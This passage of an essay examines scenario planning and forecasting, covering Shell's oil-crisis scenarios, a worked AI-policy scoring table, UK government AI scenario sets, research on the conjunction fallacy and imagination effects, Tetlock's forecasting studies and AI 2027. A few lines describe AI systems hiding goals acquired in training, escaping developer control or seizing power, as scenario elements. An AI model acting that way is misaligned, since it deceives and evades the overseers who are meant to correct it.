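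The scenarios the planners showed top managers in 1971 were less impressive. One continued existing trends, one had producer governments tripling their tax on oil, one had low economic growth, and one had coal and nuclear power replacing some oil. All four included a tax rise in 1975, when an agreement between the companies and the producers was due for renegotiation. The managers found nothing in them that they could act on.

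Wack's team then looked at what each producing country wanted. In Iran, the industry would find more oil than it pumped for about five years and less for the next five, so Iran would have good reason to raise prices instead of expanding production. In 1972 the team presented new scenarios centred on a supply crisis, and argued that business as usual would require several miracles at once.

Shell got the direction right but the date wrong by about two years, and the trigger was a war between Israel and its neighbours, not a negotiation. The summary printed with Wack's article rightly credits Shell's planners with preparing managers for the crisis "if not the timing". Other people had also seen trouble coming. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history by Jenny Andersson that draws on the archive of Shell's scenarios, notes that in 1972 President Nixon had to acknowledge a coming fuel shortage. OPEC,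 the producers' organisation, had argued since 1967 that oil was limited and that its price should reflect this. Since people reached much the same view without scenarios, Shell's foresight is weak evidence for the method.

The evidence that foresight raised Shell's profits is weaker still. Mind Tools itself calls Shell's rise a stroke of good fortune, and reports that senior managers had largely dismissed Wack's warnings a few months earlier. If so, the managers can't have changed much in response. Oil projects also take years, so new wells or refineries are unlikely to explain a jump in one year's profits. There is no way to know how Shell would have done in 1973 without scenarios, and companies misled by their scenarios have little reason to publicise it.

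An example from 1981 is better because Shell acted differently from its rivals. According to the summary of Wack's article, Shell sold its surplus oil before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling after the outbreak of the Iran–Iraq war. But Wack ran Shell's scenario team, so the account may not be independent.

Andersson also found that Shell used scenarios in ways that had little to do with testing plans. It shared early ones with British and American policymakers to warn them about OPEC. She argues that the company later used scenarios to promote a future in which innovation would overcome any limit on natural resources, and that historians paid by Shell helped turn them into something of a brand. The archive contains very little about the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and Andersson concludes that the planners didn't use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide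 until the late 1980s. Testing a plan against a set of scenarios doesn't show how it would handle a danger that none of them include.

### The method, with a small AI example

Suppose a minister has the money and parliamentary time for one AI policy this year. She could license and inspect the companies that train the most powerful models. She could pay for hospitals, power companies and local councils to defend themselves against cyberattacks. Or she could subsidise small firms to adopt AI, with no new controls. A planner would take her through seven steps.

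1. She states the decision, so that the stories stay relevant to it.
2. She lists the forces that could affect the result, such as the supply of chips, public opinion, and relations between the United States and China.
3. She picks the critical uncertainties, which are the forces that matter most to the decision and that she can least predict. Here she picks how fast AI improves and how many developers can build the best systems.
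4. She combines the possible answers. Progress can be slow or fast, and there can be few leading developers or many, so she has four futures.
5. She writes a narrative for each future that explains how the world gets there from today.
6. She tests every policy in every future.
7. She chooses warning signs that would show which future is approaching.

She uses the narratives to find out why a policy might fail. In the future with fast progress and many developers, her licensing office opens on time and hires good inspectors. Eight months later, a laboratory abroad puts an equally powerful model online for anyone to download, and criminals use it to attack hospitals. The office has nobody to inspect and no licence to revoke. She therefore gives licensing 1 out of 10 in that future, and fills in the rest of the table the same way.

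| Policy | Slow, few developers | Slow, many developers | Fast, few developers | Fast, many developers | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License developers | 4 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay for cyber defence | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Subsidise adoption | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Licensing scores 10 if progress is fast and a few companies control it, but its score falls to 1 if the minister is wrong only about the number of developers. Subsidies work best if progress is slow and are useless or harmful if it is fast. Cyber defence is the best policy in only one of the four futures, but it never scores below 6. It is also never more than 4 points behind the best policy, while licensing can be 6 points behind and subsidies 8. A cautious minister would probably pay for cyber defence.

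The scores are invented, and in a real exercise they would still be people's judgments. But each score has a story behind it, so a colleague who disagrees can say which part of the story is wrong. For example, he might reply that the licensing office could make internet companies block the foreign model. The group can then argue about whether blocking works, which is more useful than arguing about whether licensing is a good idea in general.

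The RAND paper *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests some concrete warning signs. Planners who had assumed that AGI was far off should reconsider if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI had substantially automated more than half of AI research. The paper warns against tying automatic responses to such signs, because AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached other remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy.

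### The planners' answer to Bacon

Bacon thought that poets make the world look the way people want it to look. Planners address this partly by writing several stories that can't all suit the same wishes. Wack's answer was that the stories were meant to change managers' mental models, the assumptions that determine what a manager notices and how she interprets it. As Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* explains, the price of oil had come to depend on the political choices of producing countries as well as on reserves and drilling. A manager who thought only about geology would have had no reason to follow politics in Tehran.

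A story can correct that even if its events never happen. This is why Harvard Business Review (2013) could say that Shell's method was never really about prediction. The consultancy Rohrbeck Heger quotes Wack as writing that protection against risk was only part of the purpose, and that discovering options managers hadn't known about mattered more in the long run.

I think planners can fairly give this answer, but they still have to show that people judge better after working through scenarios, since a gripping story about the wrong danger also changes what people notice. Showing this would take experiments, and Wack relied mostly on his own experience.

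*Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious about what stories contribute, concluding that narratives are important to planning but are "no guarantee of success, serving only to animate the body of experience". It was written by 20 academics at the University of Southampton and draws on two workshops, one with 62 participants and another at which a former head of Shell's scenario team spoke.

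Their paper surveys how different disciplines think about the future. It doesn't compare plans made with scenarios to plans made without them, so its conclusion is a considered opinion. Wack would have accepted much of it, since he wrote that even good scenarios are not enough unless managers take part in the thinking.

The disagreement is about the word "only". Shell's planners already had estimates of Iran's reserves and production, and they knew that governments look after their own interests. They still learned something by combining these facts, just as Simplicio could learn from beliefs he already held. So animating experience can produce new conclusions. But the planners reached their conclusion through arithmetic and reasoning about motives, which they could have put in a memo. The narrative added a way to get busy managers to follow the reasoning, which seems to be roughly what Townend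 and colleagues mean.

### Scenario sets for AI

Governments now use the method for AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) presents five scenarios that British officials prepared quickly in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit. They chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Removing the implausible and incoherent ones left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. These range from "AI Disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", in which one system may have become too general for anyone to test properly.

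The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced all of these stories in June 2026. It uses six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI matches most people at most mental work, and they differ mainly in whether people keep a role in that work or lose their jobs. In "Take-Off", AI systems outperform experts at nearly everything from 2029, and they hide goals they picked up by accident during training.

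None of the stories in either set includes new policy from the British government. The office admitted in the earlier report that it is implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. It left policy out so that officials could add their own and see what would change. Quoting "Take-Off" as the government's forecast is therefore a mistake.

The choice of stories still involves predictions. The lowest capability score in the 2026 set describes AI far more capable than today's, and even in "Slow Burn" AI writes nearly all code by 2030. No scenario has AI stop improving in 2026, so officials can't use the set to see which policies would waste money if it did. The new scenarios also generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used, although the office acknowledges that this might not happen. The 2023 set included such a future, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5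 out of 5 for capability and only 2 for use.

Readers also can't estimate the likelihood of a bad outcome by counting the bad scenarios. In 2023 the office left out largely benign futures because it wanted to give policymakers problems to solve.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also has five scenarios, each with two endings. The think tank sorts the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. In "Big AI", for example, a few companies' AI agents become part of daily life. In one ending, digital workers drive growth at the expense of labour. In the other, the companies become so powerful that even governments can't challenge them.

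To build the set, the Centre for Future Generations cut its 25 parameters to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The staff discarded combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity. They say they left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy.

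That choice is sensible for someone preparing for emergencies but poor for an official considering a ban on powerful open models. She would see the harm a ban might prevent, but not the future in which such models do little damage and a ban would only take away their benefits.

The "Plateau" scenario shows why planners need to keep checking their stories against events. In it, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026. But in June 2026 the Government Office for Science reported that leading models could complete software tasks of about 4 minutes roughly half the time in March 2024, and tasks of 12 hours at the same rate by February 2026. Progress could still level off, but it would have to happen later than in the story.

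### Whether plans can be ranked without probabilities

Neither organisation assigns probabilities to its scenarios. Critics argue that nobody can rank plans without some view, even an unstated one, of how likely each future is. If the minister adds up the scores in each row of her table, she is treating the four futures as equally likely. If she picks the policy whose worst score is highest, a single bleak future can determine her choice, however improbable it is.

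Suppose her colleague suggests a fifth future, in which an AI system escapes its developer's control and ordinary cyber defences fail. Licensing scores 2 there, because inspectors sometimes catch the problem in time, and the other policies score 0. Licensing now has the highest minimum score, 1 against 0 for the others, so adding this future has changed the decision. If she refuses to add it, she is in effect giving it a probability of zero.

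Some planners reply that probabilities are misleading when so much is unknown. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right, which leads people to rely on them until the world changes. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts predicted that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Errors like this are a good reason not to trust a single number, but they don't justify treating every future as equally likely. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its scenarios, but it still expects a few large companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI. That makes "Open Frontier", where many companies and countries compete, one of its less likely futures.

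A more convincing reply is that the minister can often manage with very rough probabilities. Let p be the probability of fast progress with few developers, and suppose that the other three original futures share the rest equally. The average scores are then:

licensing = 10p + (4 + 2 + 1)(1 − p)/3

cyber defence = 6p + (6 + 6 + 7)(1 − p)/3

Licensing and cyber defence are equally good when p is one half, so she should prefer licensing only if she thinks this future is more likely than all the others together. She doesn't have to decide whether p is 20% or 35%, because cyber defence is better in both cases. It is robust because it remains the best choice over a wide range of beliefs.

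The RAND team recommends a similar approach. It advises governments to first fund things that help in every future, such as technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. It also advises them to identify the policies that make sense only if AGI comes early or only if it comes late, so that they know what to reconsider as evidence arrives. The team also takes seriously the harm that preparing too much can do. Early regulation can favour large companies over new ones and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost, and people can use a frightening enough scenario to justify almost any amount of spending.

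Even the recommended investments are not fully robust. The team acknowledges that many of them may not be ready in time if AGI arrives within the next few years. For example, a testing institute that takes five years to build would not help if AGI arrived in three.

Language models drafted most of the RAND report, as its team discloses. People directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text, removing some citations to papers that didn't exist. The report reviews existing research and contains no new experiments, so the strength of its advice depends on its arguments and sources, which readers can check.

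### Adding forecasts to scenarios

Planners can also use scenarios and probabilities together. Peter Scoblic, who studies strategic foresight, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, proposed this in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), a Foreign Affairs essay. Forecasters are best at precise questions about the near future, but planners care about large changes many years away. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested using scenarios to produce clusters of short-term questions whose answers would show which future is becoming more likely.

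The minister could do this with her four original futures. Say she gives a 40% chance to fast progress with few developers and 20% to each of the others. Cyber defence then has a weighted average score of 6.2, and licensing 5.4. She wants to know whether anyone will release a downloadable model as good as the best private one within a year. She puts the chance that nobody will at 80% if the world is heading for few developers and 20% if it is heading for many.

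A year passes and nobody has released such a model. This observation has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 in favour of few developers. The probability of fast progress with few developers rises from 40% to about 57%, and licensing now scores 7.1 against 6.1 for cyber defence. She can start drafting the licensing law before the year ends if forecasters with good records are already 90% sure that nobody will release one.

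The RAND team also wants forecasters to ask conditional questions. If the minister knows only that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening, she has little to guide her decision, because she can't tell whether her policy would change that figure. She would learn more by asking forecasters how likely the disaster is if she licenses developers and how likely it is if she doesn't. Their answers could replace some of the guesses in her table, although forecasters can never check both, since she will either license developers or not.

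It is unclear how far to trust such forecasts. The team reports that forecasting platforms do well on precise, short-term questions, but nobody knows whether this skill extends to something as distant and ill-defined as AGI. Even short-term forecasts about AI have gone wrong. When the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and practised forecasters underestimated progress, and a panel of forecasters with excellent general records did so by the widest margin. Given errors like these, a probability of 57% is too close to the minister's dividing line to be much help in her decision, whereas 80% would give her better reason to switch to licensing.

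## How imagining a scenario changes judgments of probability

The minister reads four detailed stories about the future before she estimates her probabilities. Psychologists have tested since the 1970s how such stories affect people's estimates. In many of their experiments, people judged an event more likely after imagining it, even though they had learned nothing new about it. Adding details can also make a story more convincing while making it less probable.

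### Why detail makes a story less probable

For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, because A happens every time both happen and may also happen without B. Suppose someone steals a leading AI model in 200 of 1,000 equally likely futures. An engineer with gambling debts can be the thief in at most those 200, and presumably in far fewer. "An engineer with gambling debts steals the model" is therefore less probable than "someone steals the model", although many readers would find it easier to believe.

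A story's probability falls quickly as steps are added. The ten-step story in the comparison with Galileo's stones had about a 35% chance of coming true, with each step 90% likely given the ones before it. If each step is 80% likely instead, the chance falls to about 11%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them fairly likely and may never notice that the whole story is unlikely.

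The other 89% is hard to picture because the story could go wrong at any of ten points, and failure looks unlikely at each one. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warned in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that judging probabilities by scenarios makes an outcome seem too likely when it depends on a series of likely steps, such as a careful plan succeeding, and too unlikely when it can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the same plan failing.

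### The conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. When the researchers said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made this mistake. Adding feminism made the combination seem more likely because it fitted the description of her.

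Adding a cause or a motive can also make a scenario seem more likely. The researchers told 171 students about John P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and asked them to rank what the police might conclude. One possibility was that he had killed an employee, and half the students were also given a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police. Of the students given the motive, 50% ranked the killing as more likely than John P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% of the others, although he could have killed the employee for many other reasons.

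Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to judge an act with a stated motive as more probable than the act alone when the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't the first thing that comes to mind. Skilled scenario writers look for causes that meet these conditions.

Professional forecasters made the same error. In July 1982, the researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

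They got similar results with other events. Forecasters at the congress also put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Among 245 Canadian students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

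Some psychologists think the Linda problem mostly shows how people interpret language. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" might take the first to mean that she isn't a feminist. This can't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman also found the error when they asked people to bet on dice rolls without mentioning probability. More than 60% of participants bet on a sequence of rolls over a shorter sequence contained within it. People do much better when a question asks how many out of 100 cases fit each description, so anyone reading a scenario could ask about its likelihood that way.

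A more charitable reading of the Istanbul result is that the story reminded people of something they had overlooked. A forecaster who hadn't thought about Poland had a good reason to raise her estimate of a diplomatic break once someone mentioned Poland. On this reading, the people who saw the bare question made the mistake, because they forgot a way a break could happen. The experiment can't settle whether this reading is right. Neither event took place in 1983, but one year without them is almost no help in choosing between 0.14% and 0.47%.

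### When imagining an event makes it seem likely

Kahneman and Tversky used the term "simulation heuristic" for judging how likely an event is by how easily one can imagine it. The heuristic often works because common events are usually easier to imagine. It goes wrong when something other than the event's frequency, such as a film or an experimenter's instructions, has made it easy to imagine.

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 students were asked, before the 1976 American presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined a Carter victory rated it as more likely than students who imagined a Ford victory did. The request to imagine a Carter victory was equally likely whether or not Carter was going to win, so it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have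 changed the students' estimates.

The effect was inconsistent in a second experiment, in which Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or bad season for a college football team that had just been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, asking students to explain the imagined event as well as picture it made no further difference. The leading account had been that hypothetical events come to seem likely because people explain them, but these results suggest that picturing an event is enough.

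Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter extended this work in 1982 to events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. In another experiment, some householders in Arizona heard about the advantages of cable television, while others imagined themselves enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the advantages later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who heard about them. The subscription rates show that imagining something can affect decisions, but not that it produced a mistaken belief.

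Being able to imagine a scenario easily can sometimes make people's judgments more accurate. In 2004, *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reported two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder defendant whose DNA matched the evidence. They took his claim of coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. In a large city there may well be such people, and a juror who can't picture them could convict an innocent man. Similarly, an official who has never imagined the theft of an AI model might underestimate its probability, and a story about one could improve her estimate. Whether it does depends on how far off her estimate was and how much the story changes it.

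### Tetlock's scenario exercises

For the research behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over almost 20 years. The experts he called foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and are more willing to change their minds, generally forecast better than those he called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything.

Tetlock also put some of the experts through scenario exercises about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by the economist Jason Collins, describes the Canadian exercise. When the experts were asked simply whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should. Tetlock then split the possibilities into many detailed branches, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility.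 The probabilities for the branches added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes.

This result is harder to justify than the one from Istanbul. A person who remembers a neglected possibility should raise her estimate of it, but she should then lower her estimates of the alternatives. Totals above 100% mean that the experts found each branch more plausible as they considered it and didn't lower their estimates of the others to compensate.

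Scaling the probabilities back until they add up to 100% doesn't correct the error. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. She then considers four different routes to a break-up and judges each one 20% likely. Her probabilities now total 160%, and scaling them down gives a 50% chance of a break-up, although she has learned nothing new about Canada. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts made a similar adjustment, and that the foxes' accuracy still fell to the hedgehogs' level.

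The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) adds that the exercises raised the experts' probabilities for events that didn't happen, and that they most harmed the forecasts of foxes who specialised in the country being forecast. Hedgehogs had dismissed the strange hypotheticals. Specialists probably did worse because they knew enough to make every scenario believable. This is awkward for scenario planners, who look for knowledgeable and open-minded participants.

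There were only two topics, and one of them, Canada, came very close to a different result. In October 1995, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. A forecaster who had raised her probability of a break-up would have scored badly, but with a few more votes for sovereignty she might have looked wise. The totals of 158% and 209% would have been wrong whatever the result of the vote.

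### Results in the other direction

Some experiments support the use of scenarios. When people are asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains some future quantity, the range they give is usually too narrow. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, reported experiments in which people gave wider ranges after working through several scenarios. He argued that the method uses one bias to counter another, because the details that lead people to believe each scenario too readily also make them less sure of their original view.

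Widening people's ranges improves them only if they were too narrow, which a researcher has to check by counting how often the true value falls inside them. Tetlock's foxes may be an example of people who were asked to imagine scenarios when they didn't need to, whereas the hedgehogs resisted the exercise despite needing it.

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested a different benefit in 2013 and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias. This is the tendency to choose differently when the same result is described in another way, for example as saving 200 of 600 jobs or as losing 400. Reducing this bias makes people's choices more consistent, but their forecasts can still be wrong.

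In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues ran field experiments in which practising experts judged long-term investments in freight transport before and after using scenarios. Their use of experts makes the results more relevant to governments than those of experiments on students. The experts' opinion of an investment tended to rise if it looked useful in the scenario and fall if it didn't. Using several scenarios led them to favour more flexible investments. It did not simply make them less confident, although Schoemaker's results might suggest it would. Flexibility is often sensible when the future is uncertain, but it usually adds to the cost of an investment, and nobody could tell at the time whether these experts were right to favour it.

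These three studies measured the width of a range, resistance to framing and opinions of an investment, not how well people predicted later events.

### A test against real events

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) tested whether training made forecasters more accurate. In the first year of a tournament sponsored by American intelligence, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. The forecasters then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012, and the researchers scored them on the 85 questions that closed that year.

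They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that then happens scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, she scores 1.62. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. These are the average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, according to when people made their forecasts:

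| Forecasters and training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, people with scenario training did better than those with no training, and people with probability training did better still. Both differences were statistically significant. The benefit of scenario training was small, and it was clearest in the first week, when people had little news to go on. In the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams. The researchers kept only probability training for the second year.

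This is the best evidence that scenario methods can improve forecasts, but it isn't clear which parts of the training helped. It taught people to imagine more futures, and it also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. That last mistake had ruined the foxes' estimates in Tetlock's earlier exercises. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, lists checking the probabilities' total alongside exploring assumptions and considering the best and worst cases.

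The tournament's questions also stayed open for only about three months on average. A forecaster can get better at such questions without getting better at judging a story about AI that covers several years. The tournament's forecasters were also learning a procedure to apply to their own forecasts, while most people who encounter a scenario just read one that someone else wrote.

### Yudkowsky's argument against fictional evidence

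AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky noticed that people kept bringing up films when he tried to discuss advanced AI. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argued that this damages a discussion even if nobody believes the films.

Yudkowsky points out that a storyteller has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can spread her probability over many. To illustrate the alternative, he wrote a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45% probability. A normal story leaves out these probabilities, so readers can't tell which details the author was sure of and which she made up because the story needed them.

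Yudkowsky measures information in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities, so ten bits can pick one possibility out of 1,024. He suggests that a future as specific as the one in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, takes about 100 bits to single out. Someone with 98 bits of evidence would have only four possibilities left, so nearly all the work of reaching a true answer is finding the few that deserve attention. Someone who starts a discussion by asking whether AI will put us in capsules skips that work by taking the scenario from a film script.

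Yudkowsky also thinks people treat stories as history. When somebody objects that building a very clever AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, he says, they sound as if this had really happened on another planet. He once made the same mistake himself. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, and Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, before realising that he was arguing about the abilities of a man who didn't exist.

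Much of this is persuasive, especially the point about where a discussion starts, but some of it is less well supported. He cites experiments in which glimpsing a single word strongly influenced people's estimates, but several well-known results of that type have since failed to replicate. He also goes too far in claiming that a story is never a rational attempt at analysis, on the grounds that stories don't use probability distributions.

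Weather forecasters run their models about 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. Each run follows one course of events, as a story does, and if it rains in 35 of the 50 runs, they can forecast a 70% chance of rain. A single course of events can be part of a rational analysis if the analyst has a good way of producing many of them. Scenario writers usually choose their stories for contrast or policy interest, so we can't estimate an event's probability by counting the stories in which it happens. A better way of choosing stories could in principle fix this.

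Yudkowsky also accepts one inference as legitimate. He says it would be fair to note that Vinge chose to portray the character this way, for reasons that may or may not have reflected his real forecast, and to give that choice due weight. This means asking for the likelihood ratio of Vinge's choice.

### Imagined possibilities in place of probabilities

Governments sometimes turn to stories because they distrust probabilities. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, Brookings Institution, 2020) examines this habit among officials planning for AI and other new technologies. It uses the sociologist Lee Clarke's term "possibilistic thinking", which means focusing on how bad an event would be instead of how likely it is.

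Montgomery and Nelson write that officials tend to round small probabilities down to zero. They note that American agencies did not act on warnings about aircraft as weapons before the attacks of September 11, 2001, because the plot seemed so unlikely. They add that nobody can calculate most of the probabilities for AI in war, and that an official who tries will often fall back on a rule of thumb.

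But they argue that leaving out probabilities doesn't stop people from judging likelihood. An official who reads a set of scenarios without probabilities may still fix on one of them, think it more probable because it is vivid, or become too frightened to consider probability. This is a problem for the planners' claim that their stories aren't predictions. The Government Office for Science can decline to attach probabilities to "Take-Off", but readers will probably supply their own, and the experiments suggest these will often be too high.

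Montgomery and Nelson also describe what happens when many people imagine the same disaster. They cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely way for a war to start. Preparing for a surprise attack meant keeping weapons ready to launch within minutes, which made an accidental war more likely. Planning for an unlikely scenario can therefore increase a more likely danger. In AI, they think the story of a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips distracts people from dangers they consider more likely, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power.

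Their advice is mostly sensible. They want officials to commission varied scenarios, include ordinary ones, involve experts and acknowledge any ideas taken from fiction. Their proposal that writers should change as little about the world as possible, and avoid major disruptions to technological trends, is more doubtful. It guards against extravagant stories, but it also leads writers to miss rapid change. In 2020, it would have counted against a story in which AI improved at software tasks as fast as it since has.

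The paper applies general findings about human judgment to officials without testing any. It also shows that giving a probability doesn't by itself prevent errors of judgment. Montgomery and Nelson quote Yudkowsky, who admitted that he once gave a 90% chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018, and that this later seemed to him "like complete gibberish".

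### Whether the main features are enough

Defenders of scenarios, such as Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, reply that only the main features of a story need to come true. The first three steps of the ten-step chain have about a 51% chance of all happening. If a government would have to act after step three, it hardly matters that the other seven steps are unlikely to all happen.

The ending of a story is also at least as likely as the whole story. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can help to stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and set bounds on probabilities. A reader who believes that each of the ten steps is 80% likely has to accept at least an 11% chance of the ending. If the ending is a catastrophe, an 11% chance is alarming, so the story's improbability is not enough reason to dismiss it.

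This bound depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. It falls to about 3% if each step is 70% likely and to about 0.6% if each is 60% likely. People who have just read a well-told story will struggle to tell 80% from 60%, because plausible causes and vivid details push their estimates up.

Most of the probability of a broad outcome usually comes from outside the story. Let q be the probability that the same ending comes about if the story doesn't happen:

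P(ending) = 0.11 + 0.89q

If a story has an 11% chance of coming true, and q is the chance of the same ending if it doesn't, then the ending has about a 64% chance when q is 60% but only about 15% when q is 5%. The story contributes 11 percentage points in both cases. A reader can't choose between 15% and 64% from one story alone, because she also has to know how many other routes lead to that ending and how likely they are.

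So the reply is correct that a low joint probability doesn't refute a scenario's main features, but it gives no reason to think those features are probable. Showing that they are requires a separate argument, for example that several different routes all involve the automation of AI research.

The reader also needs to know in advance which features are the main ones. Suppose a scenario makes 20 separate claims, each with a 30% chance of coming true. On average, six will. Afterwards, an admirer can call those six the main features and conclude that the scenario was accurate, while a critic can use the other 14 to argue that it wasn't.

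## Scenarios written as forecasts, and how AI 2027 has been graded

A writer can head off that argument by putting dates and figures into the story before anyone knows the outcome, so that others can check all of them, not only the ones that came true. Kokotajlo has done this twice, in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) and *AI 2027* (2025).

Kokotajlo separates forecasts from fiction by the writer's purpose. In an interview with jasmi.news, he accepted that *AI 2027* also entertains readers and persuades some of them that everyone is going to die, but he said the team didn't choose the events for those purposes. On this view, a thriller writer can restyle a forecast without turning it into fiction, as long as they don't change the events.

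Readers couldn't see how the AI 2027 team made its choices, but they can compare the scenario's predictions with what happens. Kokotajlo thinks this is one of the best reasons to write scenarios. When people never publish forecasts, nobody can show that they were wrong, which makes it hard to tell who understands AI and who only sounds as if they do.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo wrote the first version in a couple of hours at the AI Impacts workshop. He then worked on it half-time for about two months, by his own rough guess, and published it as a blog post that goes year by year to 2026.

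In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed the exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which Alexander said had not happened.

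Both wrong dates were too late, one by roughly a year and a half and the other by more than two years. The propaganda error was different because it concerned how people would use the technology rather than how fast it would arrive.

Alexander's main evidence for the post's accuracy is that it reads like a somewhat garbled history of the four years that followed, although Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Some of the details are good. For example, Kokotajlo reasoned that once everyone was talking to chatbots, people would ask them about their feelings. Companies would then train the chatbots to give dull, approved answers, and customers would demand more personality.

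This is impressive, but Alexander was describing an overall impression. He didn't count how many of the post's claims came true, so we can't get either of the rates in a likelihood ratio from his verdict. Kokotajlo told Sun that dozens of people could probably have written something as accurate, but they were busy with their jobs at AI companies and research groups. If he is right, the accuracy came from knowledge that many insiders already had, and the scenario was a way of writing it down.

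### How the team wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* took about five people more than half a year of full-time work. Kokotajlo began it with Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranks first in a RAND forecasting programme, and the others joined later. They wrote the scenario in chronological order from the end of 2024, pausing at the strangest part of 2027 to play war games, which gave them ideas such as the lie detector. They considered using one of the games as the scenario but decided to write their own version.

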